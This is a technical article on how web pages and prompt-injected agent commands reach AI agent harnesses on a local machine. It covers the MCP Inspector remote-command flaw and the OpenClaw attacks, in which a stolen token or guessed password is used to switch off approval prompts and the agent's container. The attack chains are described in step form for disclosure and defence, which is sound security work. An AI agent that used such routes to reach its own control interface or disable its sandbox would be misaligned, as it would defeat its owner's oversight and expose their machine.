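# Security of AI agent sandboxes against web-based attacks

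## Background on browser security and agent sandboxes

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run shell commands, open web pages, edit files and call other services over the network. Much of the text an agent reads comes from strangers, and models also make mistakes, so developers commonly run the agent's commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses its code can reach. Many agents run on a personal computer alongside their owner's web browser. A web page in that browser can send requests to other programs on the computer, which may include the program that starts the agent and sets its sandbox's limits. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers disclosed several cases in which such requests, or closely related ones, got past an agent's sandbox or reached a program that no sandbox covered.

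The web techniques in these cases, and the defences against them, are much older than AI agents. Developers of public websites have dealt with forged requests since well before 2011. The target is newer. It is a local program that can run commands for its owner and often lacks protections that any webmail service would have.

### The parts of an agent on one machine

When a developer installs an agent on a laptop, the model usually runs on a provider's servers. The model only takes in and returns text, so it cannot act on the laptop by itself. A separate program, the harness, turns the model's text into actions and enforces the agent's permissions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) describes how this works in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, and in several similar systems. When an event such as a chat message or a scheduled job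 arrives, the harness assembles a prompt from the agent's stored instructions, its memory, tool descriptions and the message, and sends it to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches its step limit.

One of the tools is normally a shell, which lets the model run almost any program on the machine. The shell is the part that developers most often put in a sandbox. The harness usually stays outside because it has to start the sandbox and keep the settings and access keys.

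Many harnesses open a control interface through which the user can give the harness tasks and change its settings. The interface is an API or socket that listens on loopback, the network address (127.0.0.1, or localhost) that programs on one machine use to reach each other. These settings can include the sandbox's own, such as which folders the agent may write to, which commands need the user's approval, and whether the sandbox is on. Anyone who can send commands to such an interface doesn't need to break out of the sandbox, because they can change its settings.

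The control interface needs a password even though other computers cannot connect to loopback. A connection over loopback shows only that the sender runs on the same machine. The user's browser also runs there and executes code from every site the user visits.

The agent may also have a browser. In some setups, this is a separate program that the harness controls and that isn't signed in to any accounts. Other products build the agent into the user's existing browser, which gives it access to the accounts the user is signed in to. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, the security firm Trail of Bits' account of its tests on several such products, reports that they automatically reuse the user's cookies for the agent's requests.

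### Origins and the same-origin policy

A browser runs code from many sites at once and separates them by origin. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard that first described the idea in full, defines an origin as the combination of the scheme (http or https), the host name and the port, a number that distinguishes services on the same host. Two addresses share an origin only if all three match, but their paths can differ.

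Barth explains why an origin includes the scheme and the full host name. If browsers ignored the scheme, an attacker who can tamper with an unencrypted connection could alter the http version of a site and use it to attack the https version. The full host name matters because sites under one domain may not trust each other. At a university, for example, a student's home page should not have the privileges of the server that manages grades. On a single laptop, mainly the port distinguishes one origin from another. A dashboard on port 3000 of localhost and a database on port 8080 are two origins, and a news site is a third.

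CS 161's *Same-Origin Policy*, a chapter of a university textbook, describes the comparison of origins as string matching. The browser does not compare the numerical addresses that host names lead to. Barth lists the resulting reliance on the domain name system (DNS), which translates host names into these addresses, among the scheme's weaknesses. In DNS rebinding, an attacker exploits this reliance by switching their own host name to a local address, and the browser then treats a local service as the attacker's site.

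The same-origin policy is the set of restrictions that browsers apply based on origin. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* notes that there is no single such policy, because the details differ from one browser function to the next. For network requests, a page can generally send information to another origin but cannot read the response. It can still display another site's images or run its scripts. A server can also opt in to sharing its responses through Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS).

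Browsers block the reply to a cross-site request but let the request through, even though a request can do damage on arrival. They allow it because hyperlinks work by sending requests from one site's page to another site. W3C observes that if a browser forbade all such requests, each origin could link only to itself.

Browsers restrict what a page can send to another origin. WHATWG's *Fetch*, the current standard for browser requests, lets scripts send GET, HEAD and POST requests without a prior check, as long as any body has a content type that an ordinary web form can produce. For anything else, such as a DELETE request or a body labeled as JSON, the browser first sends a "preflight" request and proceeds only if the server's response allows it. MDN's *Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS)*, part of Mozilla's reference for web developers, explains that form-like requests need no preflight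 because forms could already post to any origin before scripts could. Anyone who writes a server must therefore already be protecting it against forged submissions, and scripts that send the same requests don't add to the risk.

That argument rests on an assumption about the people who write servers. The assumption is reasonable for a public website, but much weaker for a tool that a developer wrote for their own machine and perhaps never thought of as a website. The protection of the preflight is also easy to lose by accident. If a local service expects JSON but doesn't check the Content-Type header, it will accept JSON that a page sends as plain text, which the browser sends without a preflight.

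WebSockets, two-way connections that stay open, need separate precautions. Barth warns that supporting them can introduce vulnerabilities. The best-known is cross-site WebSocket hijacking, in which a page from another origin opens a WebSocket to a service that does not check where the request came from. The page can then both send and read data.

### Cross-site request forgery

Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) exploits a web page's freedom to send requests to other sites. Suppose someone is signed in to a webmail service. At login, the service gave the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser returns with every later request so that the service can recognise the user. The user then opens a recipe page, where a hidden script fills in the webmail service's mail-forwarding form with a stranger's address and submits it. PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)* explains that browsers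 send a site's cookies with requests to that site even when a page elsewhere caused them. The forged request therefore looks valid, and the service begins to forward the user's mail. The attack works even though the recipe page cannot read the service's response.

Web developers have good defenses against this attack. A mail service can put a random secret in its forms and reject any submission without it. The same-origin policy stops the recipe page from reading the form, so the page cannot obtain the secret. The service can also use the SameSite setting on its cookies. According to http.dev, a reference site on web protocols, browsers send a cookie set to "Strict" only with requests from its own site, and they also send one set to "Lax" when the user follows an ordinary link from another site. With either value, the recipe page's form would arrive without the cookie and the attack would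 fail.

A control interface on loopback can be more vulnerable than the mail service, because it may not use cookies at all. The blog Educated Guesswork explains that a browser's authority comes from its place in the network as well as from cookies. A browser behind a company firewall can reach servers that outsiders cannot, and if those servers rely on the firewall to keep strangers out, they will answer the browser's requests without a cookie. The same applies to loopback, where the network is a single machine. If the control interface has no login, it will accept a forged request because the request comes from that machine, and SameSite cannot help because it only withholds cookies.

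### The Origin and Host headers

A service can often distinguish its own dashboard from a stranger's page by two headers, which are lines of metadata at the top of a request. Corsfix's *How to Set the Host Header in Fetch (JavaScript)* describes the Host header as the domain the request is intended for, and the browser derives it from the address the page requested. The Origin header gives the origin of the page that caused the browser to send the request. If the recipe page posts something to a control interface on the reader's laptop, Host contains localhost and a port number, and Origin contains the recipe site. A control interface that accepts only its own dashboard's origin would reject this request.

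The check works because the browser sets both headers and a page's script cannot alter them. MDN's *Forbidden request header* lists Host and Origin among the headers that the browser fully controls. The browser's control over Origin prevents a hostile site from passing its requests off as the target's own, as is clear from a proposal that rdcronin (2025), a Google engineer, filed with colleagues at Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft.

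Browsers do not send the Origin header with every request. The copy of Mozilla's reference on web.nodejs.cn notes that they omit it from certain GET and HEAD requests to another origin, made in a restricted mode in which the page cannot read the response. A missing Origin header therefore does not prove that a request came from a harmless local program, and a service that changes a setting in response to a plain GET request is exposed even if it checks Origin when it is present. In contexts that the browser treats as privacy-sensitive, Barth's standard has it send "null" instead of an origin, and a service should not include that value in its list of trusted origins. Current browsers also send a newer header, Sec-Fetch-Site, which marks a request as cross-site or same-site, as web.dev's *"Same-site" and "same-origin"* describes. A page's script cannot forge this header either, because browsers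 reserve all header names that begin with "Sec-".

These browser restrictions do not apply to ordinary programs. A web page must go through the browser to reach the network, but a command-line tool or script can open its own connection and set the headers to any values. Because it is not a browser, the proxy that Corsfix sells can set the Host header to a value the customer chooses before forwarding a request. Browser extensions with the right permissions can also rewrite Origin. rdcronin therefore advises server developers not to rely on Origin alone to protect sensitive data. An Origin check on an agent's control interface can stop a hostile page in the user's browser, but not a command in the agent's shell, which can set the Origin header to the dashboard's origin. Stopping that command requires a secret that the agent's code cannot read or a network rule that blocks the connection.

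### Server-side request forgery, prompt injection and the confused deputy

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chooses from inside the server's own network. For example, a chat service may preview links by fetching each page a user posts and displaying its title. If a user posts the address of an internal system, the service may fetch that and display what it finds. The server sends the request itself, without a browser, so no same-origin policy hides the reply. An agent's tool for fetching web pages has the same structure, because the addresses it fetches can come from text the agent reads.

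Prompt injection is text in content an agent reads, written so that the model follows it as an instruction. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a direct form, in which the attacker is the user and types the instructions, from an indirect form, in which the attacker controls a web page, email or document that the agent processes for somebody else. The indirect form is the one that matters when the user is the victim. It works because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text, and Pirch and colleagues note that current models cannot reliably separate the two. Defences help somewhat, but in one set of experiments that Chhabra and colleagues cite, attackers who adapted to each of eight defences succeeded about half the time. Pirch and colleagues argue that a harness should remain secure even if the attacker fully controls the model's output.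 This is surely the right assumption for a sandbox, since one that depends on the model's good behaviour adds little protection.

A confused deputy is a program with authority that someone without that authority can manipulate. The browser in the webmail example is a confused deputy because it holds the cookie and the recipe page can get it to use that cookie for the page's purposes. Similarly, an attacker can exploit the link-preview server's position in the network, or use prompt injection to exploit an agent's tools. Barth calls the underlying design problem "ambient authority". Under the same-origin policy, a script's rights depend on where its page came from rather than on which specific resources it was given, so an attacker who gets a script into the right page gets all of that page's rights. A loopback service without a login has a cruder form of the same flaw, since any program on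 the machine can command it.

### What a sandbox restricts

A sandbox limits several things, each configured separately. File restrictions determine which folders a program can see and which it can change. Process restrictions determine which other running programs it can observe or interfere with. A system call filter limits the requests it may make to the operating system's kernel, and network restrictions determine which addresses it can contact. Pirch and colleagues point out that on Linux, separate namespaces give a process its own view of the file system, other processes, the network and user identities. An administrator can enable some of these without the others. Code in a sandbox with its own file system and the host's network may be unable to open private documents but still able to connect to every service on the host's loopback address, including the control interface of its own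 harness.

Pirch and colleagues tested four agents: OpenClaw; IronClaw, a rewrite with security as its main aim; Nanobot, which keeps its code as small as possible; and NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper, which runs a whole OpenClaw instance inside a container. They ran each agent in a virtual machine that they reset before every attack, and used a monitor in the kernel to record what happened to files and connections. Five attacks tested the sandbox by trying to overwrite the agent's code, extract its system prompt (the standing instructions that the harness gives the model), list environment variables, collect credentials and change the configuration. Another attack tried to make the agent fetch an arbitrary web address.

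| Agent | Sandbox attacks that succeeded (of five) | Arbitrary web fetch |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 5 | succeeded |
| IronClaw | 1 (configuration change) | succeeded |
| Nanobot | 0 | succeeded |
| NemoClaw | 1 (system prompt) | blocked |

Nanobot's sandbox stopped every attack on the host's files and secrets, but the agent would still contact any web address an attacker named because Nanobot does not filter network traffic. NemoClaw's filter blocked such requests, but its wrapper leaked the system prompt. OpenClaw does not use a sandbox by default, which explains its result. The table should not be read as a ranking. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three attempts, and they switched on Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default, so a typical Nanobot user would have less protection than its score of zero suggests.

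Pirch and colleagues also put attacks on an agent's web management interface out of scope, reasoning that web security research already covers the protection of websites. This leaves a relevant gap, since several of the disclosed cases were possible because harness developers had not applied that research to their control interfaces.

### Where an attack starts

An attack can begin when the user follows a link or an advertisement to a malicious page in their own browser. The page's script then sends requests to any service listening on loopback. These requests never pass through the sandbox, so it cannot block them. The browser's rules still apply, so the page normally cannot read the replies, and any Origin header its requests carry is accurate. Researchers found vulnerabilities to this kind of attack in OpenClaw and in MCP Inspector, a debugging tool for the Model Context Protocol (MCP).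 MCP is an open standard that agents use to connect to tools, often by starting a local program.

The hostile page can also load in the agent's browser. The attacker then doesn't need to lure a person, because the agent routinely opens unfamiliar pages, and a search result or a link in a document may be enough to lead it there. The same browser rules apply, but this browser may run on the same host as the harness and so be able to reach the harness's loopback services. AutoGen Studio, Microsoft's graphical tool for building agents, was vulnerable to this kind of attack.

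An attacker can also supply only text. An instruction injected into a web page, code repository or email leads the model to run a command in its own shell, and the command connects from inside the sandbox to the control interface or another service on the machine. The DeepSeek Harness case involves requests forged from inside the sandbox in this way. Because no browser is involved, nothing withholds the reply or ensures that the Host and Origin headers are truthful. The remaining defenses are the sandbox's network restrictions and any checks the service makes before acting on a request.

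## MCP Inspector and commands sent from a web page

MCP Inspector is a debugging tool from Anthropic, the AI company that created MCP. Developers of MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents, use the Inspector to call those tools by hand and look at the replies. In versions before 0.14.1, any web page that a developer visited while the Inspector was running could start any program on the developer's computer. The flaw, CVE-2025-49596, has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. The program ran directly on the host with the developer's own rights, so the attack did not have to get past a sandbox. It also did not need a model to misbehave.

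### A proxy that starts programs on request

The Inspector consists of a dashboard and a proxy. The dashboard is a web page on port 6274 of localhost where the developer picks an MCP server and tries its tools. The proxy, on port 6277, carries messages between the dashboard and the server. The dashboard needs the proxy because many MCP servers communicate over stdio, a program's standard input and output streams. To use stdio, a client has to start the server itself, which a web page cannot do. The dashboard therefore sends the proxy a request containing a command and its arguments, and the proxy runs the command.

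The proxy is therefore the part that starts programs. An MCP server can be any executable file, so the proxy will run any command it receives. Tenable, a security company, noticed this while watching the traffic between the two parts. Its researchers sent the proxy a command that only waits ten seconds, and the proxy ran it. AutoGen Studio had a similar endpoint.

The proxy did not check who sent it commands, and OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, classes the flaw as missing authentication. According to Tenable, the proxy also listened on every network interface by default, so anyone on the same office network could send it commands without using a browser. By default, it also ignored the Host header, and its CORS setting allowed pages from any origin to read its replies. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025), a report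 for the security firm Oligo, adds that some instances were reachable from the open internet.

Some developers may not have known that they were running the proxy. Lumelsky points out that the quickstart guide for MCP's Python toolkit recommended a development command that starts the Inspector by default. Tenable put the Inspector's downloads at more than 38,000 a week. The proxy's port number was predictable, so an attacker's page did not have to search for it. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* (2025) explains that the port numbers 6274 and 6277 spell MCPI and MCPP on a telephone keypad.

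The attack was ordinary cross-site request forgery and did not need a cookie. When the developer opened a page, the page's script sent a request to the proxy's port, and the proxy started the program specified in the request. The request was a plain GET with the command in the URL, which needs no preflight under the Fetch standard, although Tenable describes the browser sending one and the proxy's permissive CORS setting letting it through. A stricter CORS setting would have kept the page from reading the reply but would not have stopped the program from starting.

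An attack can work even if the web page cannot read the proxy's reply. Docker illustrates the theft of a private key with a request that makes the proxy run a program to print the key. As written, the example would not deliver the key to the attacker, because the request is sent in a mode that prevents the page from reading the reply. Tenable's demonstration instead started a program that opened its own connection to the attacker's machine, which the same-origin policy does not restrict, and gave the attacker a remote shell.

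### What 0.0.0.0 Day added

Lumelsky's demonstration page sent its requests to 0.0.0.0 instead of 127.0.0.1. A server that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections on all of the machine's addresses. Android Authority reports that some systems treat 0.0.0.0 as an invalid destination, while others treat it like loopback. If a system treats it like loopback, a request to 0.0.0.0 reaches local services, and Lumelsky notes that this includes services that listen only on 127.0.0.1. Oligo publicised the problem in 2024 as "0.0.0.0 Day", and Lumelsky says it is 19 years old.

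Attackers found 0.0.0.0 useful because Chrome had begun to restrict the usual address, 127.0.0.1. Under a scheme called Private Network Access, Chrome let a page contact private addresses, including 127.0.0.1, only from a secure context, which broadly means a page loaded over HTTPS. The scheme did not at first cover 0.0.0.0, so a page loaded over plain HTTP could use it to reach services that Chrome blocked at 127.0.0.1. Luo (2023) proposed in *Intent to Prototype* that Chrome block 0.0.0.0, and Google's *Private Network Access on hold* reports that Chrome later added it to the restricted range. In June 2025, Lumelsky still called the flaw unpatched in Chromium and Firefox. Both accounts can be right, since HTTPS pages could still use the address after Chrome's change.

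Tenable's page successfully attacked the Inspector using 127.0.0.1, so the attack did not need 0.0.0.0. The same-origin policy never stopped a page from sending such a request, although Docker says the browser flaw let pages bypass that policy and calls the flaw "the critical enabler". Using 0.0.0.0 bypassed a separate, partial restriction that Chrome placed on private addresses.

Oligo and Tenable also described a version of the attack that uses DNS rebinding. The browser treats the proxy as part of the attacker's site, so the page can read the proxy's replies as well as send it commands. Tenable cautions that success depends on the victim's browser and operating system.

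### The reports and version 0.14.1

Oligo reported the flaw to Anthropic on April 18, 2025. Anthropic replied that another researcher, whom Lumelsky does not name, had reported it on March 26 and that a fix was under way. The public vulnerability record appeared on June 13 and Oligo's article on June 27. Tenable, which had separately reported the flaw to Anthropic, later complained that some of the publicity left out its part in the discovery. The attacks that Oligo and Tenable describe are their own demonstrations, although Docker's article presents the case as one of a series of real-world breaches.

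The defaults changed in version 0.14.1 block different routes to the proxy. The proxy now listens only on localhost, which blocks connections from other computers. This does not block requests from a hostile page, because they come from the developer's own browser on the same machine.

The new version checks request headers to block attacks from web pages. It accepts only localhost origins with the dashboard's port, so it rejects requests whose Origin header contains another site's address. Browsers omit that header from some GET requests to other sites, including the kind in Docker's illustration, and the check would stop those only if the proxy also rejected requests without an Origin header. Lumelsky's claim that the fix closes the browser attacks completely therefore seems too strong for the origin check alone. According to Lumelsky, the fix also verifies the Host header, which deals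 with DNS rebinding. In that attack, the browser still puts the name of the attacker's site in the Host header, so the proxy can reject the request.

The session token protects against the widest range of attacks. Each time the Inspector starts, it generates a random secret, prints it in the developer's terminal and includes it in the link that opens the dashboard. By default, the proxy refuses requests without the token. Neither a page on another site nor a stranger on the network can read the terminal or the link, so their requests fail regardless of the address or headers used. Lumelsky compares this to the system in Jupyter, a popular tool for running code in a browser. The token gives weaker protection against programs already on the machine, which may be able to find the link in the browser's history, and developers can turn it off with a setting whose name begins with "dangerously".

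Even after these changes, a request with the right token can run any command with the developer's permissions, because the tool needs this to work. Some projects install their own copy of the Inspector, so Lumelsky advises developers to upgrade each of those as well as the global copy.

### Permission prompts for local addresses

Browser makers have been trying to protect local services that lack such checks. In addition to its rule about HTTPS, Private Network Access was to require the browser to send a preflight before a page could contact a private address, and the local service would have to opt in. Google planned to enforce this from Chrome 130 but put it on hold because of compatibility problems. Under its replacement, Local Network Access, the browser asks the user for permission instead of requiring the service to opt in.

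The new scheme sorts every network address into three classes, which MDN's *Local network access* defines by who can reach them. Anyone on the internet can reach a public address, only devices on the same network can reach a local one, and only the device itself can reach a loopback one. When a public site sends a request to a local or loopback address, or a site on the local network sends one to loopback, the browser holds the request until the user gives permission. The Inspector's dashboard needs no permission because it is also on loopback. Google (2025) defines the classes by the address a host name resolves to, which the same-origin policy ignores, so switching a host name to loopback should not be enough to avoid the check.

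Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is built, announced the change for Chrome 141, but the University of Illinois' *Google Chrome Local Network Access Permission* dates the prompt's arrival to Chrome 142. The first version covered a page's scripted requests, the images and other resources it loads, and its embedded frames, but not WebSockets. Chrome 147 extended the prompt to WebSockets and to WebTransport, a newer kind of two-way connection, on April 7, 2026, according to Google's *Chrome 147* (2026). The team had postponed the WebSocket change several times while it talked to the developers affected. In Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026), an engineer put WebSocket connections to local addresses at roughly 0.1% in Chrome's usage statistics, and suspected that anti-fraud scripts inflate the figure by probing visitors' machines.

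Firefox followed in the summer. Mozilla had introduced the restrictions gradually from version 151, and its *153.0 Firefox Release* (2026) announced on July 21 that they were on by default for all users, covering both programs on the same device and other devices. Firefox 154, which was out by late August, extended them to WebSockets, as CyberInsider reported on its release. WebTransport seems to have been left for later, because Mozilla engineer smayya, in *[LNA] Enable LNA Restrictions for Websockets*, notes that its tests stay disabled.

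Safari was well behind. On July 21, 2026, Gower proposed the basic check for WebKit, Safari's engine, in *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub* (2026), and noted that no native permission prompt existed yet. A companion proposal, *Wire the Local Network Access check into NetworkResourceLoader* (Gower, 2026), would apply the check to actual network traffic and was still open at the end of that month.

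Even Chrome's version does not apply in WebView, the component Android apps use to display web pages, where the permission is always granted. As of Chrome 147, it also did not apply to main-frame navigation, in which a page sends the whole tab to a new address. That exception matters for flaws like the Inspector's because a tab that moves to a loopback address sends a GET request to it, and a GET request alone could make the unpatched proxy start a program.

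When the prompt does appear, the user decides whether to allow the request. Chrome's wording for loopback is "Access other apps and services on this device", according to QZ, which makes QZ Tray, a locally installed program that web applications connect to. The prompt identifies the site but not the program the site is trying to contact or what it would do there. Some requests are legitimate. WICG's draft standard, *Local Network Access*, gives the example of a company sign-in page that contacts an authentication app on an employee's laptop, and QZ tells its customers to grant the permission. Firefox users can allow or block a site for one visit or have the browser remember their choice, according to Mozilla's *Control personal device and local network permissions in Firefox*.

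The permission is also broad. According to the prompt's wording, a user who allows a site to reach one local program allows it to reach the others too, and an attacker who gets a script into that site would have the same permission. Company administrators can set Chrome to grant the permission to every site, which restores the old behaviour.

People may also stop reading the prompts. In *Local Network Access Standard*, a master's thesis at Radboud University, van Ieperen found that many websites send local requests, mostly because of bot-detection scripts, developer error or attempts to contact an installed program. He warns that these false alarms could teach users, especially less technical ones, to accept every prompt. He also found a technical bypass, which browsers could close by showing the prompt before attempting an encrypted connection to a local address. He still considers the standard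 a step towards a safer internet, which seems right, because a prompt gives a careful user a chance to stop an attack that used to be invisible. But a developer who works with local tools all day has more reason than most people to click "Allow", so the author of a local service can't treat the prompt as a substitute for a token.

### What a container does and does not stop

Docker proposes a different remedy: running MCP tools in containers, which are restricted environments with their own view of the file system, processes and network. Docker makes the best-known software for running containers, and its article promotes the company's MCP Gateway, which runs MCP servers in containers and connects agents to them. According to the article, the gateway makes attacks like the one on the Inspector impossible.

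The protection Docker's article describes comes mostly from running the gateway over stdio rather than from the container. Docker recommends this mode, in which the gateway opens no network port, so a web page has nothing to contact. The design is sound, but it would work equally well without a container. Docker notes that its before-and-after comparison of attacks applies only to stdio. For the gateway's other main mode, which serves several clients over a network port, Docker concedes that a container "doesn't prevent DNS rebinding attacks against the exposed port". The gateway also doesn't replace the Inspector, because a developer who wants to test a server from a browser needs something the browser can reach.

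If that developer had run the vulnerable Inspector in a Docker container, they would have had to publish its ports to use the dashboard, which means having Docker forward connections from ports on the host to the container. A hostile page would then have sent its request to the same port as before, and the proxy would have started the attacker's program inside the container. The container would have prevented the program from reading the developer's other files or interfering with programs on the host. The program could still have used whatever the container held, such as the source code under test and any access keys the MCP server needed. Unless the developer had also restricted outgoing traffic, it could have sent all of this to the attacker.

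How much a container limits the damage also depends on what its owner connects to it. Docker's sample set-up for running the gateway itself in a container publishes a port and gives the container access to the Docker socket, which programs use to tell Docker to start and stop containers. The socket is mounted read-only, which protects only the socket file and does not restrict the commands a program sends through it, although Docker describes this setting as a way of maintaining security. An attacker who took over this gateway could tell Docker to start a new container with access to the host's files.

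## OpenClaw and the control interface that could switch off its sandbox

OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent that Pirch and colleagues included in their tests, can run its shell commands inside a Docker container. Until the end of January 2026, a hostile web page could switch that container off. The flaw, CVE-2026-25253, has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and affects every version before 2026.1.29. OpenClaw's control interface decided whether commands ran in the container or directly on the host, so an attacker did not have to find a weakness in the container.

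### The gateway and its dashboard

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot. Luz (2026) reports in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* that the project went from 9,000 to more than 100,000 GitHub stars in five days.

OpenClaw's harness, called the gateway, is a WebSocket server that listens on loopback port 18789. It runs the chat sessions with the model, stores the configuration and access keys, and takes commands from clients, including a command-line tool, phone and desktop apps, and the Control UI, a dashboard that runs in the user's browser. Companion apps called nodes can also register with the gateway from other devices and let it run commands on those devices or read their contacts.

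Unlike the early versions of MCP Inspector, the gateway required a credential from its clients, either a user-chosen password or a token, which is a long random string. The dashboard kept the token in the browser's local storage, where a site can save data between visits. Browsers separate this storage by origin, so a page on another site could not read the token, and an attacker had to get the dashboard to send it.

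### How a link gave away the token

depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), published by a company that sells automated code analysis, traces the theft through the dashboard's code. The dashboard could take the address of its gateway from a parameter in its own web address. It saved whatever it found there without checking it or asking the user. It then connected to the saved address as soon as it loaded, and its first message included the token. An attacker therefore needed only a link to the victim's own dashboard that named the attacker's server as the gateway.

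In depthfirst's demonstration, a hostile page opened the dashboard in a background window, so the victim did not have to click that link directly. The same-origin policy did not prevent the theft because the dashboard was a confused deputy whose own script read the token and sent it.

According to OpenClaw's advisory, published in OSV as *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), the attack works on any installation whose user has logged in to the dashboard, even if the gateway listens only on loopback. This is because the victim's browser makes the outbound connection that carries the token. Chrome's Local Network Access prompt would probably not stop this step either, because it exempts main-frame navigation and the token then goes to a public server rather than a local one.

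If the gateway was reachable from the internet, the attacker could now log in to it from their own computer. According to depthfirst, most users run it on localhost, where a remote attacker cannot connect even with a valid token. To use the token there, the attacker had to send commands from a page in the victim's browser, and a second flaw made this possible.

### Cross-site WebSocket hijacking

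An attack with several steps is hard to carry out through ordinary requests when the attacking page cannot read the replies, because the attacker cannot tell whether a step worked or get the information needed for the next one. A page can read replies over a WebSocket, and OpenClaw's gateway takes its commands over WebSockets.

A WebSocket begins as an HTTP request to switch protocols. *Hijacking the Agent* (Layani, 2026), a report on a similar flaw in the coding assistant Cline, describes the steps. The browser adds an Origin header with the site of the page requesting the connection, but it does not send a preflight request. If the server accepts, it replies with status code 101 and the connection opens. The browser does not check this reply for a CORS header, so the page's script can use the connection immediately.

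Layani attributes the difference to the browser having no later HTTP response to withhold. This is only part of the reason, since a browser could check the 101 reply itself for a permission header. The protocol instead leaves the decision to the server. The browser can identify the site making the request, but only the server's developer knows which sites should have access. The WebSocket standard, RFC 6455, recommends but does not require that servers check the Origin header. If a server skips the check, any site can connect to it. When a hostile site does so, the attack is called cross-site WebSocket hijacking.

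On public websites, this attack usually relies on the user's cookies, as cross-site request forgery does. OpenClaw's gateway instead expected a token in the first message, so the missing origin check alone gave an attacker little. An attacker who had the token still needed a way to reach a loopback gateway, and the missing check let the attacker's page connect and authenticate with the token.

Luz found that in early 2026 an HTTPS page could open a WebSocket to loopback without any prompt in Chrome, Edge and most configurations of Firefox. Chrome's permission prompt did not yet cover WebSockets. Safari blocked the connection because it does not let HTTPS pages open unencrypted WebSockets, even to loopback, but that rule does not cover pages loaded over plain HTTP.

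### Turning off the approvals and the container

By default, OpenClaw asked the user before it ran a dangerous command. The user could also configure it to run shell tools in a container. The gateway managed both protections through the API it used for other administrative tasks, and the stolen token gave an attacker permission to change them.

In depthfirst's attack, the page sends one request to stop the approval prompts and another to make the agent's commands run on the host. The page can then run any command with the gateway's permissions. This happens within milliseconds of the victim opening the page, and the victim does not have to type or approve anything.

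The container's restrictions still worked, but the gateway no longer ran commands inside it. A stronger container, or even a virtual machine, would not have helped if the same interface could turn it off. Users who had set up the container were therefore no better protected from this attack than those who had left it off.

depthfirst notes that OpenClaw's developers had designed these protections for threats from the agent's side, such as a model that follows an injected instruction. For that purpose, it is reasonable to let the user change the settings from a dashboard, provided the agent's own commands cannot reach the control interface (in the DeepSeek Harness case, they could). The mistake was to let one token both operate the agent and remove its restrictions. If the gateway had required a second credential, or a confirmation outside the browser, before weakening the sandbox, the stolen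 token would still have exposed private messages and access keys. But it could not have moved commands out of the container.

The security company Ethiack found the same flaw independently and built a different attack. *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026) describes a web page that also steals the token and connects to the local gateway, but then sends the agent a message asking it to run commands. The article doesn't describe a step that turns off the approvals or the container, so either might have limited the damage. By contrast, depthfirst's attack worked against a user who had both protections on because it sent requests to change those settings.

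### What version 2026.1.29 fixed

Ethiack used Hackian, an AI system that tests software for vulnerabilities, to find the flaw. Hackian began testing a live OpenClaw gateway on the afternoon of January 26, 2026, and confirmed the flaw less than two hours later. Ethiack reported it that evening, and OpenClaw's maintainers merged a fix on January 28. They released it in version 2026.1.29 on January 30, according to The Hacker News (2026).

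The fix makes the dashboard ask the user before it connects to a new gateway address. This stops the silent theft of the token, but a user who clicks "confirm" without thinking will still send it to the attacker. The release did not add an origin check, according to SonicWall's *From Token Theft to Full System Takeover*. Anyone who obtained the token another way could still use the rest of the chain.

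In March, GitLab's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp* (2026) recorded another way the token could be exposed. When OpenClaw's Mac app opened the dashboard, it put the gateway's token and password in the web address. The dashboard then saved the token in local storage, where any script running on that origin could read it. The flaw put a reusable administrator credential in more places from which it could leak, though it did not by itself send the token to an attacker.

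Later updates added an origin check. SonicWall reports that the check rejects a connection if the Origin header is missing or invalid. Otherwise, it accepts the connection if the host in Origin matches the Host header, if both are loopback addresses, or if the origin is on a list the user configured. These rules would have blocked the connection from depthfirst's page, because the page's origin was a public site and its request went to localhost.

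The rule that compares the two headers is weaker against DNS rebinding, the technique in the NemoClaw case, because both headers then contain the attacker's host name and match. Unless the gateway also checks that the name is one it expects, only the token or password blocks the attack. The loopback rule is also broader than necessary, since it accepts pages from any other local service, such as a web application the developer is testing on another port.

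### ClawJacked: guessing the password from a web page

By late February, the gateway checked origins, but not for every client. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes a second attack, ClawJacked, that exploited this gap. Oasis Security sells software that manages access for AI agents, and Luz wrote its technical report on the attack. The hostile page guessed the gateway's password instead of using a stolen token, and three weaknesses made this practical.

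First, the gateway checked the origin only if the client identified itself as the dashboard or the web chat. OpenClaw's developers had exempted the command-line tool and the native apps because these do not run in a browser and have no web origin to check. But the gateway could not verify a client's type, so a hostile page could identify itself as the command-line tool. The browser still sent the attacker's site in the Origin header, but the gateway ignored it.

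Second, the gateway did not limit password guesses over loopback, and it did not count or log failed ones. It locked other clients out for five minutes if they exceeded ten attempts a minute. In Luz's tests, a script in a browser made over 300 guesses a second. At that rate, it could try a list of 10,000 passwords in about half a minute. Under the normal limit, the same list would take more than 16 hours, and the victim would have to leave the page open the whole time.

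Third, the gateway automatically approved new devices that connected over loopback. Normally, a new device needed the user's consent even if it had the right password, a step OpenClaw calls pairing. Pairing should have stopped an attacker who had guessed the password, or at least alerted the user. But the gateway used a connection's source address to decide whether the device was local. A page in the user's browser connects from the same address as the user's own tools, so the gateway paired it without a prompt.

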